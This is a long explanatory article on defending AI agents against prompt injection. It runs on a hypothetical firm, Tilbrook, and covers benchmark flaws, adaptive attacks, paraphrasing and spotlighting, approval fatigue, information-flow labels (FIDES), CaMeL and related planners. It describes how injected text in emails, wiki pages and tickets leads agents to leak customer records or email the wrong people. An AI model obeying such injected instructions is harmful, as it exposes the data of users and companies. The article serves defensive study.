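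Bhagwatkar and colleagues became suspicious of the tests because such a simple design had earned a perfect score. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text overwrites material the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails whether or not it obeys the attacker. In other tasks, messages are counted so strictly that one extra message turns a success into a failure. After the researchers fixed these flaws, GPT-4o with no defense completed 72% of its tasks under attack, up from 61%.

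Agent Security Bench, another test they used, had a worse problem. It forced the attacker's tools into the agent's plan and then counted their use as a successful attack. Once the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate dropped from 74% to 9%.

Their main complaint was that the attacks were too weak, since most follow a fixed format that a language model easily recognises. The researchers therefore built three attacks for AgentDojo's Slack suite, trying each one only if the previous one failed. The standard attack never got past the Sanitizer. Attacks that disguised the instruction as harmless material succeeded in 12.5% of cases. In the last stage, another model revised the attack over ten rounds using feedback from the defence, which added 17.5 percentage points and brought the total to 30%. PromptArmor, a competing filter that detects injections and removes them, failed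 in 75.5% of cases. The zero in the table therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt.

### Rewording the prompt or the document

Some defences need only a changed prompt or one extra model call. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) compared several of them on 45 tasks with synthetic financial, legal and general documents. The injected passage imitated the professional language of the surrounding document and tried to plant a false conclusion, such as a lower risk rating, rather than request a tool call.

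Besides spotlighting, Pai tried sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the document, and paraphrasing, which has a second model rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent reads it. This tends to remove the authoritative tone the attack relies on.

| Attack success against each model | No defence | Spotlighting | Sandwiching | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
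| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

Only paraphrasing helped on all three models. Spotlighting halved the attack success rate on Claude Haiku, did nothing on Llama and barely changed the result on Gemini. Each rate is based on only 90 trials, and the drop on Haiku was from thirteen successful attacks to six. Even so, a company that chose spotlighting because it worked on one model could get no protection on another.

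Paraphrasing added only one or two seconds and a fraction of a cent per document, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with it than without. However, Pai used small models and synthetic documents, and real company documents are longer and messier. Paraphrasing would also work badly for some jobs, since an engineer who asks about a fault may need the customer's exact error message.

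In about two thirds of the attacks that got through, the agent's answer had the same form as a legitimate conclusion. A list of permitted addresses would not have stopped these attacks, because no data left the company.

### Why a small failure rate may be too high

Willison (2025) does not accept any of these percentages as security. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he writes that in application security "99% is a failing grade". Engineers can allow for ordinary faults with a margin of safety because those faults happen by chance, but an attacker looks for the 1% that a filter misses and then uses it every time.

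If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Tilbrook's support address will accept a hundred emails, so if *p* is 1%, an attacker who sends that many has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's coding test illustrates. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. It succeeded in 13, in some of them more than once. Adding probes, which scan tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut the number to four. A company can't easily find out whether its own deployment resembles those four.

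Anthropic points out that its test favours the attacker, who could optimise against the same scenarios used in the test. It says a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up, and that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. This argument is reasonable for a system built in-house but much weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise in private. Zenity's researcher did something close to this with Cursor.

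### Removing one of the three conditions

Willison's alternative is to remove the agent's access to private data, untrusted content or outside communication. Outside communication is generally the easiest to remove, because the agent can still read everything and answer questions about it. Ordinary code can block it by checking each address against a list before the application loads an image or makes a request, and injected text can't override that check.

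OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* is a thorough version of this approach, an optional setting that OpenAI describes as "not intended for everyone". With it on, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, may not show images from the web, and can't download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode are turned off. Injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer, and OpenAI doesn't promise that no data will escape. Willison welcomed the setting because it relies on fixed rules that no AI system has to evaluate, but he also took its existence to imply that ChatGPT's default settings offer weaker protection.

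OpenAI advises administrators of connected business apps against any write action whose result an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. Checking who can see the result is a better test than looking for unfamiliar web addresses. It would have ruled out the Atlassian attack, because the outsider could read the agent's reply.

Lists of permitted addresses are also harder to maintain than they appear. Agentforce's list failed in both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, and Willison's collection of reports from November 2025 to July 2026 includes gaps in the address rules of Google's and Anthropic's agents. But these are ordinary bugs that a vendor can fix permanently, whereas nobody can permanently fix a model's tendency to follow instructions.

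A company can instead restrict what the agent reads, as Cursor advised its users to do. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email agent that processes only messages from trusted senders. For an agent that writes code inside a company, Meta suggests filtering every data source by "author-lineage", meaning who wrote the material. But such filters need a record of authorship, which Tilbrook's wiki has lost.

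### Agents that need all three conditions

The practical objection to Willison is that many useful agents, including Tilbrook's, need everything he would remove. Meta's rule is meant to accommodate such agents. Under the rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. The third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that can delete records but can't send them anywhere. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

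The rule allows some compromises. An agent may browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Or it may keep sending email, but only to trusted recipients. Tilbrook could limit its agent to addresses in the customer database, which would stop customer records from going to a stranger's server. The same limit achieves little for a helpdesk agent, because it has to answer whoever filed the ticket.

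Meta admits that some uses people want won't fit the rule, such as background jobs where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that users may approve requests without checking them. For many business agents, then, following the advice to remove a condition means adding an approval prompt.

### What an approver can see

An approval prompt is simple to build. The application pauses before a risky tool call, shows the user the tool and its arguments, and waits for a yes or no. OpenAI also trains its models to follow a written policy on when to pause. In OpenAI's tests, which used ambiguous instructions in realistic workplace software, the policy cut harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the model itself applies the policy, the policy probably guards better against carelessness than against an injection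 that has already changed what the model is trying to do.

Approvals only work if the person giving them pays attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A sandbox, which isolates the tools so that they can't do damage, avoids the repeated approvals but needs new configuration for every capability.

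Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for fatigue among users of its coding agent, who approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. But Claude Code's ordinary users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, so people do seem to read a request when it is rare and they can tell what it is for.

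Anthropic addresses this by having a classifier review each action, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an outside evaluation of auto mode, which combines this classifier with probes on incoming text, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against them without extra safeguards. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%.

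Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier is better than asking people to click all day, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation and said he would rather run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

Even a rested and attentive reviewer could miss a leak when the action looks routine, a problem these studies don't measure. The testers saw a command that was dangerous on its face, but in the Atlassian demonstration the final action was only a comment on a ticket. A reviewer who expects a comment may check its tone and accuracy without asking why it contains a particular piece of internal data. In the attacks that hid data in an image address, there was no tool call to approve.

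At Tilbrook, the account manager has asked for a batch of emails to customers, and each approval prompt shows a recipient and a message. The agent added one of the recipients because of a paragraph that a stranger sent to the support address the week before. The manager would reasonably assume that this recipient came from the customer database like the others. The prompt would have to show which text led the agent to add the recipient and who first wrote that text, but the wiki page names only the scheduled job.

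## Labels on data and checks before each action

Under information-flow control, ordinary code decides whether to allow a risky tool call. Its supporters assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they try to limit what a fooled model can do. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can make an agent do anything its user could have asked for. The software around the model should therefore copy the labels on data that tools return to everything derived from that data, and check the labels before each call.

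Unlike a filter's verdict, a label depends on the text's source, not its wording. The outsider who sends Tilbrook a hundred emails can word each one differently, but all of them will be marked untrusted as long as Tilbrook's software labels email correctly.

Supporters also expect fewer approval prompts. Microsoft's researchers would ask the user only when a tool call breaks a rule. The prompt could then show where the untrusted data came from, or who would be able to read something they couldn't before. Tilbrook's account manager had neither piece of information.

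### Lattices and joins

The mathematics of data labels goes back to Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Each piece of data has a security class, and information may flow only where the ordering of the classes permits. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, traces today's two kinds of label to other early models. Confidentiality labels follow Bell and LaPadula, who barred sensitive data from destinations not authorised to receive it. Integrity labels follow Biba, who barred low-integrity data from influencing actions that need more trustworthy inputs.

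A lattice here is a set of labels in which some are more restrictive than others and any two have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels.

In the integrity lattice of "trusted" and "untrusted", the join is untrusted if either input is. In the lattice of reader sets, a smaller set is more restrictive, so the join is the intersection, and only someone who may read both inputs may read the result. Costa and colleagues combine the two lattices, so each label consists of an integrity level and a reader set.

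Suppose a Tilbrook support engineer asks an agent to deal with the ticket about the leaking valve. The ticket is untrusted, and both the support team and the customer who wrote it may read it. The agent also opens an internal billing record, which is trusted and open to support and finance. Anything the agent writes from the two together has this label, where ⊔ stands for the join:

(untrusted, {support, customer}) ⊔ (trusted, {support, finance}) = (untrusted, {support})

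The customer drops out because customers may not read the billing record, and finance drops out because it may not read the ticket.

Reader sets also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures but isn't authorised to. After the agent reads both, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it may not send Marco a reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply.

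### Two policies and what they allow

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows an agent to make a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows it to send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is in the data's reader set.

The table applies both policies to calls that Tilbrook's agent might propose while working on the ticket.

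| Proposed call | Label of the content | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the customer, based on the ticket and the billing record | Untrusted, {support} | Fails | Fails |
| Email to the customer, based on the ticket alone | Untrusted, {support, customer} | Fails | Passes |
| Note that only support can read, based on both | Untrusted, {support} | Fails | Passes |
| Email to the customer containing the billing record, which the engineer requested before the agent read the ticket | Trusted, {support, finance} | Passes | Fails |

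The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent one. The ticket's author could still get the agent to write the support-only note or send an email quoting the ticket, but no billing data would reach the customer. Whether Tilbrook should also apply the trusted-action policy to notes depends on whether it considers a note consequential. A false note could mislead a colleague, but a helpdesk agent that can't write notes after reading a ticket would be of little use.

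If Tilbrook required every call to pass both policies, it would block everything in the table. If it let through any call that passed either one, it would block only the email that combines the ticket with the billing record. The engineer's own email would go out because no untrusted text had influenced the request, even though the customer isn't in the record's reader set. Deliberately releasing confidential data like this is called declassification, and security researchers call it robust when an attacker's data cannot trigger it.

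Costa and colleagues chose a rule for each tool in their tests. Sending an email or a message required passing at least one of the two policies. Transferring money, deleting a file or changing a password required a trusted call, and adding participants to a calendar event required passing both policies. Their permitted-flow check also rejected any outgoing message containing an untrusted link.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

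In a basic planner that tracks labels, a single untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, along with every later call the model requests. Tilbrook's agent, for example, could read the "Known faults" page but then do almost nothing with it.

Willison had proposed a way around this in 2023, called the Dual LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which builds on the idea, describes it as splitting the agent between two models. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted data. A privileged model has the tools and passes the data along by name, without ever seeing its contents.

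Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), combines this pattern with labels. It hides a result only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planner can still see trusted fields such as a date set by the server.

Suppose the account manager asks Tilbrook's agent to summarise the "Known faults" page and email the summary to the head of engineering. Suppose also that the wiki tool correctly labels the page's text as untrusted and open to all staff, though Tilbrook's real wiki couldn't do this. FIDES would then take these steps.

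1. The manager's request enters the conversation as trusted and public. FIDES keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of everything the planner has seen.
2. The planner requests the wiki page. The tool returns several fields, each of which can have its own label. FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents of that variable. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
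4. The planner requests an email to the head of engineering and gives the name of the second variable as the body. It still hasn't read a word of the page.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the summary and checks the labels. The decision to send and the choice of recipient came from the manager's request, so they are trusted. The head of engineering is on the staff and may read the page. The email goes out.

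The outsider's paragraph reaches the quarantined model and may manipulate it, but without tools the model can do no worse than write a bad summary. In Costa and colleagues' example, an injected instruction produces an empty summary. Tilbrook could prevent this by also requiring the email body to be trusted, but then the agent could never email a summary of anything an outsider had written.

The planner can also open a variable and read its contents. FIDES then adds the text to the conversation and raises the label, so the policies may block calls they would have allowed before.

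### Tasks that depend on the data

Whether an agent can work with its sources hidden depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data contained. Let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of sequences that complete task *t* when the stored data are *d*, leaving out the calls to the planner's model. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to that set for every possible *d*:

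⋂ ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, since the planner can pass them on by name. Summarising the emails before forwarding them is also data-independent, but the planner needs the quarantined model to do the summarising. The task is data-dependent if the agent must check the emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if it finds one, because the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose its next call.

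FIDES handles this last kind of task by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is a meeting request and allows only true or false. Constrained decoding enforces this restriction by preventing the model from generating anything else. The planner reads the answer, and if it is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

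The true-or-false answer still comes from untrusted text, so using it to choose an action is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. Costa and colleagues add the data's type to its label and order the types by how much information they can hold, so that a policy can specify when endorsement is acceptable. A Boolean ranks lowest, followed by a choice from a fixed list and then free text, which has no limit. A policy might allow an untrusted Boolean in a consequential call but refuse untrusted free text. The type ordering also helps with declassification, since a yes-or-no answer drawn from a secret document reveals at most one bit of it.

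Tilbrook's original Monday request needs an endorsement of this kind because the wiki page determines which machines are affected, and so which customers should get an email. The quarantined model could pick a machine from a fixed list of, say, eight, which gives whoever writes the page log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence over the next step. The planner would then look up that machine's owners in the customer database. The outsider might get the wrong customers emailed, but couldn't add an address of their own.

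A three-bit answer is too short to carry an instruction, but even one bit can cause a loss if it decides whether to approve a refund. Costa and colleagues say only that a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to an injection. They also mention that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. A malicious document that got past the classifier would be labeled trusted.

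*Language-Based Agent Control* loosens the Dual LLM pattern in a different way. Its subagents can have tools because information-flow rules restrict what a subagent can call once it has read untrusted data. For example, a subagent can search three internal systems before it opens a stranger's email.

### What the guarantee covers

If the labels and policies are right, FIDES blocks every forbidden call, however persuasive the injected text is. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove only a property called explicit secrecy, which concerns data that the agent copies from one place to another. Explicit secrecy requires any given sequence of steps to have the same effect on public data, whatever the secret data were.

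The property does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose an agent refreshes a public status page only when a confidential report mentions a fault. The refresh contains no confidential text, but anyone watching the page can infer that the report mentions a fault. The formal model also excludes timing and the size of network messages. The proof treats the language model as deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input.

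Noninterference, a stronger property, would also prevent leaks through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because, after any call that might read secret data, the agent could in practice make no call that might change public data. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, made the same compromise.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal account of agents and information flow, argues that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, because an attacker can then leak data efficiently through control flow. AI agents fit this description fairly well, since a sentence in a document can become the agent's next action. Hiding text from the planner reduces the problem, but every value the planner reads to choose its next call reintroduces some of it.

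The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an answer is true. An injected passage can make the agent recommend a particular hotel without changing any tool call or leaking data, and Costa and colleagues do not try to stop this. They note that the text keeps its untrusted label, which an application could show to the user. Most of the attacks that succeeded in Pai's tests were roughly of this kind.

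### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo doesn't supply labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own to test FIDES. They marked a field as untrusted throughout a suite if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. If any attack arrived in the body of an email, for instance, they marked the bodies of all emails as untrusted. This gives a clean test of enforcement, but it also means that every attack arrived with a correct label, which the real Tilbrook attack would lack.

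With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers rejected them after reviewing them by hand. For example, the benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful as soon as the agent requests the attacker's tool, even if a policy then blocks the call.

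Since the checks alone stop the attacks, the case for FIDES's additional mechanisms depends on how much work the agent can still do. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. The last column is a simple average of the four suites.

| Model and planner | Policy checks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
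| GPT-4o, FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, basic | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| o1, basic | Off | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| o1, FIDES | Off | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% | 77.6% |
| o1, basic | On | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| o1, FIDES | On | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

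With both planners under the same checks, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's using GPT-4o and 16 points higher using OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the checks off, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the basic planner. Costa and colleagues report a gap of 6.3 points, but that figure applies only to o1. With GPT-4o the gap was 23.7 points, because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have.

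A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would want to compare a protected agent with an ordinary one. With o1, the ordinary agent completed 84.0% of tasks and FIDES with its checks on completed 60.8%. Part of that gap should close as models improve. The rest is deliberate, since many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to refuse. Data-dependent tasks make up about 43% of the Banking and Slack suites but 5% of Workspace.

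Travel was the only suite where the basic planner did better under the checks than the planner that hides untrusted text. Many travel tasks need only tools that may run after the agent has read untrusted text, provided that no confidential data leaves. Reading everything therefore didn't hurt the basic planner on those tasks, while hiding text lowered the other planner's performance even though the policies didn't require it.

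The tested version of FIDES didn't include constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about restricted answers, the feature that Tilbrook's Monday request depends on. Some successes were also lucky. In one banking task, a planner that couldn't read payment descriptions guessed correctly that the only payment on 1 January was for a New Year's gift.

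Both models are now old, and AgentDojo's standard attacks have become easy for newer ones to resist. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model tested resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack suite, even with no policy enforcement, so a score of zero successful attacks is no longer evidence that a defence works. The better argument for FIDES is that its design would block a forbidden call even if an attack fooled the model.

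### The release in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft turned the research into a feature that developers can switch on. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 20 May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's open toolkit for building agents, from version 1.3.0 of the core Python package. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES works only in Python, with a .NET version to follow.

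The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. A stranger files a report that asks the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The developer has left the untrusted text visible to the model, and the model follows the request. The agent reads the file with a tool that labels the contents private. When it tries to post them, the framework blocks the call because the comment tool accepts only public data. If the stranger had asked the agent to change a file instead, the framework would have blocked that too, because the file-writing tool does not accept untrusted input.

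The framework copies and combines labels automatically, but the developer has to supply the facts they depend on. Each tool that fetches data should label what it returns, either item by item or with one setting for the whole tool. For each tool that acts, the developer should specify whether it accepts untrusted input and the most confidential data it may handle. The developer also lists the tools that may run after untrusted text has entered the conversation, and connects a model to serve as the quarantined model. Without that connection, the quarantined model returns only placeholder text.

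Microsoft has given two different accounts of what happens when a developer forgets to label a tool. In the May announcement, Microsoft warned that the framework would treat the tool's output as trusted and public, so an unlabelled email tool would have let injected text through as trusted. In the documentation, Microsoft gives the default as untrusted and public and describes it as failing closed. That default does fail closed for integrity, but it fails open for confidentiality, because an unlabelled customer database would return its records as public and a limit on confidential data would not stop them from leaving.

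The release is also coarser than the research design. It has three levels of confidentiality: public, private, and a top level for personal data and credentials. It has no reader sets, so a record for support and finance and a ticket for support and the customer would both be labeled private. Microsoft's researchers do use reader lists in a separate open-source gateway that adds labels to MCP tools. They have also worked with GitHub on experimental labels for its MCP server and Copilot command-line agent.

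By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model and blocks any call that breaks a policy. A developer can have it ask the user instead, or run the checks without blocking anything to see which calls would have failed. The prompts are still basic. They show the tool and the label that caused the block, but Microsoft acknowledges that they don't show everything behind the decision. The account manager at Tilbrook would learn that untrusted text was involved, but not that it came from an email about a valve.

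Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the official notes, lists several repairs to FIDES as development continued through the autumn. Version 1.25 made it refuse a call when a tool's policy is invalid. Version 1.26.0, released on 13 November, made it treat messages cautiously if they are restored from a saved conversation without a record of their origin. Labels can evidently be lost even within a single framework, before text moves between products. The same version added another labelling option, still marked experimental.

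Four days later, someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of the package, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that both versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud services and GitHub's automation service as soon as Python started. Labels could not have helped, because the theft didn't go through an agent's tool calls. Both versions are gone from the index. In a notice of 25 November, Microsoft (2026) said that the framework's code repository would stay offline until the company confirmed it was safe, and gave no date for its return.

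## Plans fixed before untrusted data is read

FIDES chooses its tool calls one at a time, so it has to control what the planner sees at every step. An agent can avoid much of that work by planning all its steps at the start. At that point the planner has only the user's request and the tool descriptions, which contain no text written by outsiders if the company has vetted its tools. Ordinary code can then carry out the plan, and data the agent reads later may supply a name or a number but can't add an action.

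Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the planner alone deciding which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. The paper distinguishes it from data-flow security, which means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. A fixed plan does not provide data-flow security, and most of the designs below are attempts to add it.

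### Holding the agent to its plan

A plan protects an agent only if code enforces the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up a user's account number, reads an email and summarises it. No step in the plan contacts the outside world. But if the model that writes the summary can also fetch web pages, an instruction in the email can get it to fetch a web address that contains the account number.

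Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent is safe from such leaks if, by the time it first reads untrusted data, code has permanently revoked every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers only one call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

Dongol defines "safe" by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection reveals nothing that the attacker couldn't also have learned from the imaginary one. For example, suppose an assistant sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that extracts the user's availability is consistent with relative security, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting.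 The assistant would fail the test if an injection made it reveal a password reset code, which it would never send in response to a meeting request.

This standard suits business agents, which disclose information as part of their job, and nobody has to write a release policy for each task. But it only checks for leaks, so an agent passes even if it refuses every call or an injection makes it delete records.

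Revoking tools works for jobs that only need to read once untrusted text has arrived, which rules out Tilbrook's Monday request.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, lets the agent keep its tools but keeps them away from any model that reads untrusted text. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern and adds a tag to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe three components:

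1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make, along with the branches and loops that connect them.
2. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. The program calls it like any other function, for instance to get a client's name out of an email, and specifies the form of the answer.
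3. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables. The privileged model never sees them.

The interpreter also gives each value a tag, called a capability, that records where the value came from ("Sources") and who may read it ("Readers"). Computed values inherit these tags, much as they inherit labels in FIDES. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and either allows the call or denies it with a reason.

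As in FIDES, an injected instruction can still distort the quarantined model's answer, but by then the planner has finished its work.

### A planned email to the wrong person

Suppose that the "Known faults" page names a contact for each fault, normally a Tilbrook engineer. The account manager asks the agent to send the contact for the leaking valve a list of the customers who own that machine. CaMeL's planner might write a program like this one, with invented function names:

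```
page   = read_wiki("Known faults")
fault  = ask_quarantined("Which machine has the leaking valve, and who is the contact?", page)
owners = find_customers(machine=fault.machine)
send_email(to=fault.contact, body=owners)
```

The outsider's paragraph can't add a fifth line to the plan. But the quarantined model reads that paragraph along with the rest of the page and might return the outsider's address as the contact. The agent would then make the planned calls in order and email the customer list to the outsider.

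The tags deal with this at the last line. The customer database tags the list as readable by staff only, so under a permitted-flow policy the interpreter would refuse to send it to the outsider. If the page names a real engineer, the email goes through, even though the address came from an untrusted page. This check would still work if the wiki tool wrongly marked the whole page as trusted, because it relies on the customer database's own tag. A policy that checked only whether the address came from a trusted source would need the wiki's label to be right.

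The outsider could still get the wrong machine looked up, or the wrong engineer emailed.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, measured how well a fixed plan without checks on values protects agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The planner can't predict what a page will look like, so the plan needs many branches, and an attacker can design a page that sends the agent down a harmful branch the planner had already approved. These attacks succeeded almost as often against an agent with a fixed plan, a quarantined model and no policies (89.5%) as against an ordinary agent (94.4%).

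Zingrillo and colleagues then had the planner limit the sites, tools and argument values that each branch may use. No attack succeeded, and the agent's task completion rate was 97% of the unprotected planner's. But they designed the benchmark around the parts of their own defence, and counted an attack as successful once the harmful request reached the network. Agents that call business tools are also less exposed because their plans have fewer branches. Foerster and colleagues found an average of 3.7 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, compared with about 40 in their own plans for operating a screen.

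### Gaps in the tags

CaMeL's tags can miss data that influences a result through the program's control flow rather than by being copied. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example with a secret account balance. A program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter leaves the variable marked as public. An email that depends on the variable can then reveal that the balance is high.

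A second leak comes from the code around the interpreter. If a policy blocks a run, an ordinary loop tries again, and nothing tracks what the failure reveals. Whether an attempt is blocked or completed can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Both are real flaws in the tracking, but an outsider would find the balance example hard to exploit because the planner writes the program without seeing the outsider's text. The planner would have to write a leaking program by accident or because the user's task called for one. More practically, CaMeL has no proof that its tags catch every influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives such a proof for its own agent, which resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, that agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off. Turning the policies on halved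 CaMeL's completion rate.

### Plans that can change

In most tasks CaMeL can't finish, the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Three designs from 2025 relax the plan to allow for this.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model turn the request into a graph of tool calls, in which each call waits for the results it needs. The agent may add calls while it works, but only ones that read data. An, Zhang and colleagues also recognised that an attacker may want a call the plan already contains. If the user has asked the agent to pay for an order, an injected instruction could redirect the payment by changing the account number, without adding a call.

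An and colleagues use a decoy to handle instructions the agent comes across before it fills in missing arguments. The prompt invites the agent to respond to any such instructions with a separate call. The software reports that the call succeeded without carrying it out, and the model returns to the user's task as if the instructions had been dealt with. This works only if the model makes the separate call, so it isn't enforcement in the way that the graph is. An and colleagues also argue that users should avoid asking agents to act on instructions in outside content, such as paying whatever bills a to-do list mentions. A helpdesk can hardly follow that advice, because its job is to act on what strangers write.

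DRIFT has a planner write a sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from the sequence, read-only calls go ahead, but a second model checks whether any call that changes data or contacts someone fits the user's intent. If it doesn't, the agent asks the user. Before tool results enter the agent's memory, a third component removes any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that the design cut successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%. They consider CaMeL's hand-written policies too rigid for work that changes as it proceeds.

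Progent uses a list of permissions instead of a fixed sequence of calls. A model reads the request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Code checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't explicitly allow. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit any call the old ones did not. If so, the change needs approval, but a change that only tightens the rules takes effect at once. In AgentDojo tests reported in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), only 6% of updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

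The solver stops an injection from quietly widening the rules. It can't tell whether the first set of rules was already too wide.

### CapLite

In all these designs, and in CaMeL, the agent's own model writes the plan that code enforces. Xu and colleagues doubted that small models could write such plans reliably, so they built CapLite, published in November 2026, which doesn't require them to.

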